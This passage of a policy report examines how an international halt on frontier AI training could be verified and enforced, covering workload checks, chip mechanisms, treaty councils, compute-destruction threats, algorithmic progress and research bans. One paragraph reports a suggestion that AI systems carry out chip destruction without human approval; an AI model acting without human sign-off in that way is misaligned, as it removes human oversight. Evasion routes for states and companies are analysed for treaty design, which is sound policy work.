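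Honest work can also fail to match because computers round off numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different results. Cankaya cites Verde, a system that controls the order of the operations and obtained identical outputs from language models on several types of Nvidia chip. Even small error rates would still matter at the scale of a treaty. In the example with 60,000 samples, inspectors would expect to sample the forbidden project three times. If one honest segment in a thousand also failed to match, they would have to find those three cases among about 60 false alarms.

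A mismatch could come from a hardware fault, a software bug or a violation. Cankaya warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if inspectors treated every bug as cheating, but that cheating would be harder to deter if an operator could always blame a malfunction. The two sides would need to test the system for typical errors beforehand and agree on how to investigate mismatches in stages, each revealing more data.

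Baker and colleagues also describe a rule that could expose a forbidden model after training. Any model used for large-scale inference would need a declared training history. Someone who trained a model in secret could not then openly run it for millions of customers on monitored chips. The rule would not stop a project that needs only a few copies of its model or has enough hidden chips to run it.

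### Whose computer repeats the work?

The computer that repeats the work could leak the operator's secrets if the inspectors own it, or report false results if the operator owns it. Scher and Thiergart suggest a data centre that both sides trust, but call it "a tall order". *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, describes a similar scheme that combines special monitoring hardware in ordinary data centres with one data centre that both sides have verified.

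Cankaya tries to avoid the need for shared trust. Each side would bring its own computer to an isolated room at the operator's site. Both computers would repeat the work, and no result would leave the room unless they agreed. Simple optical parts, such as glass fibres fused together to split a beam of light, would let the operator see everything the inspectors' machines send out. Checking a piece of glass for tampering under a microscope is far easier than checking a processor with billions of transistors. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* similarly recommends using simple taps only to collect evidence and separate computers to evaluate it.

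Cankaya thinks the added equipment should cost less than 10% of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. For 100,000 H100s at about $31,000 each, that would mean less than $310 million, and ideally less than $31 million. Cankaya considers these targets necessary for political and commercial acceptance, but they are not estimates of the actual cost. The design is meant to use parts that companies already make, so that governments could install it within weeks or months. It is still a draft and leaves important security questions open.

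Cryptography might eventually replace the isolated room. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a system meant to let a provider commit to a particular model and then prove that this model produced a given response. Anthropic says such proofs could help check compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. They would have to be combined with compute accounting, because proof that one response came from an approved model doesn't show what the other chips were doing. Cankaya treats such proofs as a backup until they mature.

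### Mechanisms built into chips

Some checks could be built into the chip or into a secure processor attached to it. Nvidia already sells chips with "confidential computing", which runs code in a protected area. Scher and Thiergart say this could let both sides approve a program and run it without either seeing the other's sensitive data. They doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state.

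They are more hopeful about flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, known as FlexHEG. A secure processor would sit beside the AI chip, save snapshots of its memory and control which other chips it can communicate with. The processor could compare the memory with the declared job and report to inspectors only whether they match. An enclosure could destroy the chip if someone tried to tamper with it. Engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

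A chip could also carry an expiring licence and stop working unless the regulator renewed it. Such a licence could limit how long a stolen chip stays useful, or disable the chips of a country that left the agreement. The licence alone would not show what a chip had been doing, so the regulator would still need other evidence before each renewal. Whoever controlled the renewals could also shut down another country's data centres, so the two sides would have to agree on who holds that power before either would install the mechanism.

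Any built-in mechanism requires trust in the company that made it. Cankaya describes research that altered a chip's behaviour by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon. The change added no circuits and was nearly impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronic systems that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya therefore recommends giving much lower priority to making complex chips that two rival states would both trust.

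This objection is strong for an agreement between the United States and China but weaker for a cap in one country. The American government, for example, might be willing to rely on a secure processor from an American supplier to check American companies. Even then, the mechanism would have to resist tampering by owners who have their own engineers and unlimited physical access to the chips.

### If a deal came before the tools were ready

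Published estimates of when the technology will be ready vary with how much of the system they include. The UN Scientific Advisory Board wrote in 2025 that verifying how operators divide computing power between training and inference was already possible or soon would be. *Verification for International AI Governance* said that checks on data centres should be possible within a few years, given a serious effort. Astral Codex Ten, whose author has recommended grants to organisations working on the technology, estimates that Plan A's monitoring system is one to two years from being ready.

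The tools were still not ready in December 2026, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert who relied heavily on AI for research. This fits the other evidence, since the most detailed design is still a draft and Kimpson's power test appeared only in late November. The field is growing, though. In May, the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) brought together more than 100 researchers and engineers to work on ways of checking AI systems without unrestricted access to them.

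If governments agreed to stop training today, they would probably have to switch many data centres off. Inspectors would cut the power, seal the equipment and watch it with cameras. A chip without power does no computing, so the inspectors would not need to see any code or data. This would stop all the chips' work, including permitted work for customers. A million idle H100s would be about $31 billion of equipment at 2025 prices. A government could also restart the chips, which seals and cameras can reveal but not prevent.

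The largest fleets would be the hardest to justify leaving on. At 40% utilisation, OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could together perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 25 minutes and 10²⁷ FLOP in 17 days. Inspectors who could not distinguish training from inference would have little basis for letting such a fleet serve customers. David (in Somerville) argues that verification tools would allow data centres to turn back on, and that a treaty would be cheaper and more likely if those tools were closer to ready.

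Governments could let some chips keep running if they removed the fast connections between them and put inspectors on site. Under a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP, they could leave many separate groups of 10,000 H100s switched on, since each group would take about eight years to reach the ceiling. The halt's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would require much smaller groups. A group of 128 chips would need more than seven months to reach that ceiling, but only about 23 days to reach 10²³ FLOP, the draft treaty's limit on retraining an existing model. If a halt began before the tools were ready, governments would therefore have to keep more chips switched off, or divide them into very small groups and check each group every few weeks.

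## Who would run and enforce the limits

An inspector who finds an undeclared cluster, or a log that doesn't match the computing work done, needs someone with the authority to act on the finding. Under every proposal, companies would answer to their own governments. The proposals differ on who sets the limits, who checks that governments apply them, and who may punish a government that doesn't.

### Two governments or fifteen

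The draft by Scher and colleagues would put an Executive Council in charge, in which the United States and China decide by consensus. The council would set policy and appoint the head of the inspectorate, the Coalition Technical Body. The two countries would fund the technical body, and either could veto anything it does. Each would also run its own verification effort with its intelligence services and receive all the information the technical body collects, so neither would have to rely on that body for proof.

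If waiting would pose a security risk, the head of the technical body can immediately change the training thresholds, the 16-chip limit or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Scher and colleagues value the consensus rule because it makes the limits hard to weaken under short-term pressure, but it also makes them hard to tighten. If better algorithms made the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP too high, either country could block a lower one.

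Countries other than the United States and China have little say. An amendment takes effect for everyone once those two agree on it. The others can recommend changes, join discussions if the council invites them, and attend a review conference every three years.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version from If Anyone Builds It, spread power more widely. Its International Superintelligence Agency would have a conference, in which every member country has one vote, and a council of 15. The council would consist of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members serving two-year terms. No member would have a veto, and a simple majority could order an inspection or change a training threshold. The agency would do the monitoring itself and keep the details of declared training runs from other governments unless it found a violation.

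That council could send inspectors into an American or Chinese data centre even if the government objected. This power would make the regime stronger in theory, but it would also give both governments a reason to stay out. Scher and colleagues chose a small council because no agreement can work without the United States and China, and because a small group can change the rules faster. The draft treaty of November 2023 postponed the problem by leaving its agency to later negotiations.

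*AI 2040* has no comparable council. The American and Chinese governments each regulate their own companies, send auditors into the other's data centres and negotiate over what both should forbid. Astral Codex Ten describes the other countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". In an episode set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on models that keep learning while they work. American regulators want to ban the technique, but Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents threaten and shout at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban that binds both countries.

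*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the scenario, objects that international agreements are supposed to settle disputes by something other than raw power. It doubts that governments would sign a deal with no agreed procedure between arguing and destroying each other's data centres. One of the scenario's authors replied for the AI Futures Project that the team had debated how much structure to include, would gladly adopt a better structure, and considered even this loose arrangement better than the present situation.

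The gap matters because the plan needs the governments to make several difficult decisions well, including the decision to stop at human-level AI in 2035. A council with two vetoes would involve much the same bargaining, but it has the advantage that the existing limit stays in force if the two sides cannot agree.

Belfield proposes a more conventional agency in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Countries would first regulate their own developers, for example by requiring approval before training, reports on data centre use, and checks before release. An agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would monitor and certify these national systems. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, countries without a certified system could not import advanced chips.

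Losing access to chips would be a serious penalty for almost any country, since so few can make their own. The penalty would be weakest against China, which has its own manufacturing chain and is already under export controls. Belfield also suggests that the United States and its allies could do the largest training runs in a joint project. China would probably object to an agency that certified everyone's rules while an American-led group built the most advanced models.

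| Design | Who decides | Who inspects | Who can change the limits | Who punishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China council | The two governments, by consensus | Both governments, with a technical body | The technical body for 30 days, then the council | The council, or any member acting alone |
| Fifteen-member council | A majority of the council, under a conference of all members | An international agency | The agency for 30 days, then a majority of the council | Members, after a dispute process |
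| *AI 2040* | Governments, by bargaining | The United States and China inspect each other | Governments, by bargaining | The rival government, by destroying chips |
| Certified national systems | National regulators | National regulators, monitored by an agency | National regulators, coordinated by the agency | Countries that export chips |

### What nuclear and chemical inspectors can do

Scher and colleagues find a precedent for nearly every article of their draft, but caution that precedent shows only that governments can adopt a measure, not that it will work.

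The IAEA employs roughly 2,500 people and has a regular budget of just over €400 million a year. It monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). In countries that have accepted an additional protocol, its inspectors can also look for undeclared material. Member governments pass it intelligence, as they did about Iran's undeclared enrichment. But the agency cannot force its way into a site. When it demanded a special inspection in North Korea in 1993, the government refused, and the agency could only report the matter to the UN Security Council.

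The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons is smaller, with about 500 staff and a budget of less than €100 million. Countries have declared 97 chemical weapons production facilities to it, and inspectors have confirmed the destruction of most of them. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member country, and the inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the organisation's council vote to stop it. No member requested one in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

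The draft AI agreement adopts the challenge inspection but reverses the voting rule, so every council member must consent to an inspection. China and the United States could therefore each block inspections on their own territory. This is the draft's most serious institutional weakness. Scher and colleagues partly make up for it with the two countries' own intelligence work and with protection for whistleblowers, which the nuclear system lacks. Members would have to offer asylum to informants and their families, and a confidentiality agreement could not legally stop anyone from reporting a violation.

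An AI inspectorate would be affordable. The IAEA's regular budget is less than 2% of the estimated cost of the New Carlisle data centre. Finding enough inspectors could be harder than paying them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. Doing the same at the world's 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts would take about 670 to 2,650 inspectors, or twice as many if the United States and China each sent two to every site. Many of those data centres hold few AI chips, but the ones that hold many would need inspectors with skills that AI companies also want.

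The most advanced chips are easier to control than nuclear material in one respect, because very few factories make them. In other respects, chips are harder to control. They do ordinary commercial work for millions of customers, and often only the software differs between a permitted use and a forbidden one. Seizing the chips that trained a model also leaves copies of the model intact, whereas demolishing a chemical weapons plant removes the capacity it provided.

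A halt also has to work better than the nuclear regime has. India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining the NPT, and North Korea withdrew from it. Scher and colleagues note that the treaty still generally gets credit for limiting the number of nuclear states. In their view, one superintelligence built outside a halt agreement would be about as dangerous as a large nuclear war, so four exceptions in half a century would be a disaster.

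The American–Soviet missile treaties are a closer model for the US–China council. They had no central agency, and each side inspected the other, with hundreds of visits in the first few years of the 1991 START treaty. But those inspectors counted government-owned weapons, whereas most AI chips belong to private companies, which only their own governments can compel to cooperate.

### National regulators and the Anthropic case

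Domestic law would apply the cap to companies. The United States passed a law in 1998 to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention to American businesses, and Congress amended the Clean Air Act to carry out the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Scher and colleagues suggest that the government could use eminent domain to move privately owned chips into monitored facilities, which would require compensating the owners. Permanent inspection of private businesses also has a precedent, since American meat producers may not slaughter animals unless a federal inspector is on site.

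No American agency currently licenses training runs. The Commerce Department is the most obvious candidate, since its Bureau of Industry and Security licenses chip exports and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models. The Department of Energy has decades of experience protecting nuclear secrets. State and local authorities issue most data-centre permits, so a federal licence for large AI sites would add a new layer of regulation.

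The European Commission's AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models, who have extra duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can order a model off the EU market, but it doesn't approve training runs in advance. National and local authorities decide where data centres may be built. The Cyberspace Administration of China reviews many generative AI services before their public launch, while the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology licenses companies that run commercial data centres. China could probably extend these systems to training with less legal difficulty than the United States or the EU would face, but foreign governments would find it harder to tell whether China was enforcing the rules.

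In June 2026 the US government showed that it could restrict AI models using powers it already had. An executive order that month called for a voluntary arrangement giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and said it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The models returned on 1 July. Astral Codex Ten reports that the government feared people would use one of them, Claude Fable, for hacking and terrorism, and allowed its return after Anthropic promised more safeguards. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

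The case shows that the executive branch can quickly take a finished model off the market without a new law. It is much weaker evidence that the government could cap training. Export controls apply to transfers to foreign countries and foreign nationals. The rules on "deemed exports" can cover sharing technology with a foreign employee inside the United States, so they might restrict who works on a model. But export controls don't obviously limit how much computation an American company uses to train a model that it keeps to itself. A cap on training or research computing would probably need legislation.

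The government also used this power with little public explanation. In November 2026, The Information reported that officials would not disclose how the new arrangement worked (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). A secretive regulator might still be effective at home, but China would have little reason to trust that the regulator was restraining American companies.

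### From a suspicion to a response

Suppose an informant and electricity records point to a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents in a country that has joined the Scher agreement. Another member sends a formal complaint to that country's government, which has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for the same step.

If the explanation is unconvincing, the complaining country can ask the Executive Council for a challenge inspection. Once the council agrees, the suspected country has 24 hours to open the site. Until then, other members may watch the site, and their officials may search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the inspected country and the complaining country must approve the inspectors. A country can receive at most 20 such inspections a year unless the council changes the number.

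If the suspected country used its full five days and the council then decided immediately, inspectors could enter about six days after the complaint. At 40% utilisation, 1,000 chips would have reached about a fifth of the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling by then, while a cluster of 10,000 would have passed it on the third day. Staff would also have time to erase records. Removing racks of chips from a site under observation would be harder, and an undeclared cluster of that size is a violation whatever it was running.

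If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions. The technical body has to approve every transfer of AI chips, so it could also stop deliveries. An embargo would hurt a country that planned to expand, but it would do little at first to stop a training run on chips the country already has. It would be more useful for containing a country over several years. MIRI, the institute behind the draft, expects isolated countries to lose capacity gradually as their chips fail or become obsolete.

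The draft then permits "protective actions", which include sabotage by hackers, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI facilities. Except in an emergency, governments must first try measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. A government that attacks must publicly identify its targets and say what would make it stop, and it may not use the attack to seize territory or change a regime. The other members promise not to retaliate. Countries outside the agreement face the same measures.

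If the hidden cluster is in China, however, the Chinese government could veto the inspection, the finding of a violation and any penalty. To get around this, the draft lets any member take protective action on "credible evidence" without the council's permission. The council reviews the action afterwards, but the United States could veto a finding that it had overreacted. In a dispute between the two leading members, the agreement therefore provides for a few days of formal communication, after which each side acts on its own judgement.

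Scher and colleagues explicitly write the threat of force into the text because they think deterrence depends on it, and because clear rules might prevent abuse. Their examples include the bombing of Iraq in 1998, the Stuxnet computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons, so these examples are little evidence of whether the United States would bomb a data centre in China, or whether China would honour a promise not to retaliate.

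The two sides could also disagree about the evidence, especially if it came from secret intelligence. Friedman argues that Plan A would still require each side to trust the standards of evidence and the bodies that settle disputes. Each would also have to trust the other not to use inspections for spying.

### The threat to destroy chips

*AI 2040*, by a team led by Larsen, proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", an arrangement meant to make punishment possible without an attack on the rival's own territory. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the threat covers computing power built after the deal. If the deal collapsed, both sides would lose what they had gained under it.

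Scher and colleagues mention two ways to discourage countries from leaving their agreement. With a remote switch, American chips would need regular encrypted messages from China to keep running, and Chinese chips would need them from the United States. Alternatively, the United States would build its data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's data centres without striking its homeland. Scher and colleagues leave both ideas out of the draft agreement because they wanted to use as little deterrence as possible.

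Forethought examines how the threat might fail. Computing power in the scenario grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster, so one that would have taken a year at the start would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. The victim would have to detect the cheating and destroy the chips within that time, while the cheater could copy its models elsewhere, disable the switches or send troops to protect its data centres.

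The victim might also decide not to act. In nuclear deterrence, the threat of retaliation discourages a country from attacking, and here it would discourage the victim from enforcing the deal. If the United States cheated and China destroyed American data centres, the United States would destroy China's. To stop the cheater from rebuilding, China would also have to destroy American chip factories and robots, which by then make up most of the physical economy. China would suffer a certain and enormous loss to avoid a danger its leaders might consider uncertain.

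The exchange would also leave China in a weaker position. In 2040, according to Forethought, the United States has 35% of the world's computing power and China has 20%. Chips from before the deal would survive in storage, and 80% of those belong to the United States and 8% to China. Carrying out the threat would therefore leave the United States with ten times China's computing power, up from less than twice. China's threat is not very credible because carrying it out would hurt China much more than the United States.

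Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems could carry out the destruction without waiting for human approval. This would make the threat more credible but also remove the last chance for someone to notice a false alarm. False alarms are a concern because the evidence would be ambiguous. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that radar can detect a missile launch, but experts might disagree about whether an intelligence explosion had begun. The critique also raises the possibility that a government could trigger the destruction for unrelated reasons, perhaps because its economy depends less on AI than its rival's does.

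Switches carry less risk of escalation than bombs, particularly if the owner can later restart the chips. A government would be more willing to use a reversible switch against a suspected cheater, but it might also be more willing to use one in a trade dispute. Data centres in third countries create a different problem, because Mongolia and Canada would have to accept buildings that a foreign power had said it might destroy. Friedman complains that Plan A treats third parties as peripheral when the whole arrangement depends on them. The problem grows when other powers catch up. If Europe put some of its data centres within China's reach and others within America's, the United States could not stop a European project without China's help.

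### Would the regime concentrate power?

Scher and colleagues concede that an authoritarian government could abuse the agreement's controls on chips and researchers. They argue that the alternative is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that followed instructions, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. They also propose safeguards, including narrow legal powers, transparency and oversight by several countries.

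The reply is strong for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but for someone who thinks it is decades away, the agreement creates new powers now to protect against a distant danger. The proposed safeguards also depend on the governments they are meant to restrain, and at first the two council members would oversee only each other.

A critic of the *AI 2040* plan says its monitoring equipment would give governments physical access to the readable text of nearly everything that passes through an AI model, in a world where most business and politics depends on AI. The plan promises that some services will keep no record of customers' conversations. But according to the critique, it limits fully private services to 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide and services with a weaker, probabilistic guarantee to 100 million, while up to 100 billion could run with none. Fully private services would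 therefore get about a millionth of the total. The plan includes no penalty for a government that drops the privacy rules and keeps the monitoring.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thinks talk of a surveillance state is greatly exaggerated. He compares the chip rules with American controls on medicines such as Xanax, which require factories and pharmacies to register and accept inspections. He guesses that the rules might raise chip prices by a few percent, while the price of a given amount of computing power falls by about 30% a year. He also points out that AI companies already read some private conversations. About a dozen OpenAI employees reportedly debated whether to tell the police about a user who later killed eight people in Canada.

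The rules apply to factories and data centres, so the comparison with medicines addresses the fear that officials would search people's laptops, but not the complaint about what governments could read inside those data centres. Alexander concedes two other drawbacks. From 2030 the plan would forbid companies to train new models that anyone can download, and a less idealistic government might adopt that ban but drop the requirement to publish research, which is meant to spread AI among many companies. With both rules in place, the scenario projects that about ten companies in three to six countries would have at least a quarter of the leading laboratory's computing power in 2035.

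A commenter on the critique argued that every plan of this kind has a close variant that gives more power to those who carry it out, and asked why China would choose the version with privacy. The scenario's author replied that the other plans, apart from a complete halt, would be worse on surveillance. He added that Plan A would still work if far more services were private and people could still download new models. If so, negotiators could remove two of the plan's largest restrictions on freedom without giving up its limits on training.

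## How better algorithms weaken a cap, and the case for restricting research

AI could continue to improve even if every monitored chip stayed within its limits, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computation. They improve training methods, data and the way finished models are used. A cap fixed in FLOP therefore permits more capable models each year, and small, unsupervised clusters become more useful.

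### The arithmetic

Suppose methods improve by a factor g each year, so that a given level of ability takes g times less training computation than it did a year earlier. A run of C FLOP carried out t years from now then matches a larger run with today's methods:

**equivalent run with today's methods = C × gᵗ**

If algorithms become three times as efficient each year (g = 3), then after five years a training run at the halt's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would match a run of about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP using the algorithms available at the start, roughly half the size of Grok 4's. To keep the ceiling equally strict, governments would have to divide it by three every year. After five years it would be about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, below the level at which supervision of training begins under the draft treaty.

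Supervision weakens in the same way. A model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take less than 10²² after about 4.2 years. Its developer would no longer need approval, and 16 H100s outside any monitored facility could train it in 18 days.

### How fast methods improve

Most estimates of g lie between 3 and 60 a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), by Anson Ho, collects them and warns that the evidence is poor. The figure of 3 comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, who fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. The 95% range for that estimate is 1.5 to 64. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists other estimates of 3 to 4 a year, including a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

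The figure of 60 comes from Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several scores on an index of ten benchmarks, Scher measured how fast the least training computation used to reach that score fell. The yearly reduction ranged from a factor of 2 to nearly 30,000, depending on the score, and some estimates were based on only two models. The weighted average was 57, which Scher rounded to 60, and the median was 16. The median is the better guide, because one extreme result pulls the average up. Scher forecast a factor of 20 for the following year.

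Much of the disagreement arises because the estimates count different things. Ho and colleagues counted only pre-training, whereas Scher's data partly reflect later training, such as training models to reason step by step. Scher also measured how fast followers catch up with a leader, and followers can train a small model on a large model's answers, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of its training computation. At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* holds data and model size fixed and finds a gain of about 1.6-fold a year. Ho's best guess for all stages of training is a tenfold gain a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

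The table shows what these rates would do to the halt's thresholds.

| Yearly gain (g) | Time until 10²⁴ FLOP matches a run of Grok 4's size with today's methods | Time until work that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today needs only 10²² |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 13 years | 9.8 years |
| 3 | 5.7 years | 4.2 years |
| 10 | 2.7 years | 2 years |
| 16 | 2.2 years | 1.7 years |
| 60 | 1.5 years | 1.1 years |

The higher rates indicate how soon models trained under the ceiling could match today's best. They are a poor guide to how fast capped models would improve beyond that point, because distillation needs a better model to copy. If algorithmic efficiency grew by a factor of 60 a year for five years, a run at the ceiling would be equivalent to one of nearly 10³³ FLOP, over a million times larger than any known run, but no data support a projection that far.

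### Does progress need large experiments?

All of these estimates cover years when developers' computing power was growing quickly. A cap would slow or stop that growth, and progress in methods might slow too.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Most innovations saved a similar, modest share of computation at every size tested, and together they reduced it by less than a factor of ten. The exception was the switch from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, which today's language models use. The Transformer's advantage grew from a factor of about 6 at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶. When the results are extrapolated to the scale of 2023 models, this switch and a better balance between model size and training data explain 88% of the gains that Gundlach and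 colleagues could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. If they are right, much of the apparently steady progress in algorithms came from applying a few ideas to ever larger training runs, and a fixed cap would end gains from that source.

The largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the conclusion extrapolates to runs 100,000 times larger. The experiments also did not test the effect of better data, which Ho thinks may account for much of the recent improvement.

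Other evidence suggests that researchers can discover new methods with very little computing power. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible with no more than eight H100s, or with no more computation than it took to train the 2019 model GPT-2. The halt would leave both amounts unsupervised. The original work on the Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips.

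Barnett counted only the experiments in published papers, which leaves out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale. But researchers under a cap would learn to use less computation. The computation behind a typical innovation has been growing about 2.5 times a year. On current trends, the median innovation would use around 1,000 H100s by 2028, so a strict cap could slow future research more than it would have slowed past research.

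The two studies are compatible. Inventing the Transformer took little compute, but its full value showed only in large training runs. Under a strict cap, researchers could still come up with ideas like it, but they would have trouble telling which ones work at scale. Progress would probably slow but not stop. Nobody has measured by how much, so a government that relied on the slowdown to keep its cap effective would be guessing.

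### Many small sites, and longer answers

A ceiling is easiest to enforce when a large training run has to take place in one large building. In distributed training, developers split a run among many sites that exchange updates over slower connections. At 40% utilisation, about 60 sites with 16 H100s each could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, and about 5,000 such sites could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. If the slower connections halved efficiency, the smaller run would need about 120 sites. Either run would break the draft treaty's rule on pooled chips, but each site would be too small to require registration.

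The largest successful run of this kind was about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model. That is far below the frontier but fairly close to the halt's ceiling, since 0.1% of Grok 4's run is 5 × 10²³ FLOP. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, allowing fewer chips in them, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. A lower limit would bring more ordinary owners under supervision, and skilled operators might be able to disguise the traffic.

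Longer inference weakens a cap on training compute without breaking it, because a model that reasons step by step can match one trained with much more compute. Ho estimates that for early reasoning models, this was worth roughly a tenfold increase in training compute on some science and mathematics benchmarks, so a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could perform like an older, non-reasoning model trained with 10²⁵.

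Long answers take more computing power, which offers some protection. Barnett notes that if dangerous work needed a great deal of inference, it might be feasible only on large clusters that inspectors already watch. That protection would shrink as models needed less computing power to run.

### What a research ban would forbid

Scher and colleagues concluded that a halt has to restrict research as well as chips. Even if better algorithms cut the computation needed for training by only a factor of 3 a year, ordinary computers would eventually be powerful enough for dangerous training. Governments would then have to monitor people's own machines, which the group thinks may be impossible and would certainly be wrong. Progress also comes in jumps. By one estimate, the Transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years of progress at once, and a similar jump during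 a halt might come with little warning. An entirely different kind of AI might need far less computation from the start. People learn from much less data than today's models do, which suggests far more efficient methods exist.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that limits on algorithms would probably fail without limits on computation, because so many past algorithmic improvements worked better at larger scale.

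The draft treaty restricts work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts work on methods for training outside monitored facilities and on better AI chips, since an efficient chip uses less electricity and is easier to hide. An international office would decide which of this work may continue under supervision and which must stop. Member countries could not fund, teach or publish the prohibited work. Research on medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks would stay legal.

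The boundary between restricted and permitted research would be hard to draw, since a technique that improves a medical model may also improve a general one. Improvements in training data are a further problem. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, expects them to be difficult to detect and perhaps to define.

*AI 2040* takes nearly the opposite approach, publishing almost all research while steering companies towards larger runs. In an online discussion of the scenario, a reader objected that publishing research would spread the algorithm that could make the limits useless, and proposed security clearances and criminal penalties for sharing advanced methods. Kokotajlo replied for the AI Futures Project that such rules would have some benefits but would restrict speech and make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant pointed out that secrecy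 is also dangerous, because if the American and Chinese governments both held a very efficient algorithm, each could run it without the other's knowledge.

### Checking that researchers comply

Scher lists 28 ways to verify a research ban and expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective against secret projects. Governments could pay informants, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. It gives them 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors could also interview researchers, with an official from the researcher's own country present to prevent misconduct. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors interview staff at the sites they visit.

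Employment records would help investigators notice when experts disappear from public work. The draft treaty would track the jobs of people who have worked on restricted topics or now work in neighbouring fields. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to follow. Governments could also offer these staff other work, as they did in 1994 when they set up the International Science and Technology Center, which kept former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs.

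Companies still allowed to run AI would face closer checks. They might have to keep meeting notes and records of code changes, register research plans in advance, and accept resident auditors. An AI system could scan their code for forbidden work and show human inspectors only the suspicious parts. Inspectors could also examine the code of every training run on monitored chips and reject unfamiliar methods. A secret group might still invent a new method, but it could not openly run it on the world's large clusters.

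Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. If effort fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, the hundredfold gain that takes 4.2 years at g = 3 would take 42 years, and at g = 60 it would take about 11 years. These estimates probably overstate the delay, because losing 90% of researchers may not eliminate 90% of good ideas. A small group with eight chips could continue much of the work, and Scher knows of no method that would reliably find every cluster of that size.

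### The cost to science and free expression

A research ban would limit what people may write and teach, and the only American precedent is disputed. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person works privately. In 1979 the government tried to stop *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether this "born secret" rule violates the First Amendment. A ban on AI methods would affect far more people than the nuclear rule, many of whom already use the methods every day.

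Scher warns that officials could misuse the checks that enforce research restrictions for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Software that records everything on a scientist's work computer is much easier to abuse than a whistleblower hotline. Reviews before publication would also delay permitted work, particularly work that is close to what is banned.

Scientists have sometimes accepted limits voluntarily. At the 1975 Asilomar conference, biologists agreed not to run certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. Those limits applied only to particular experiments, while the draft treaty would prohibit the main research of several large companies.

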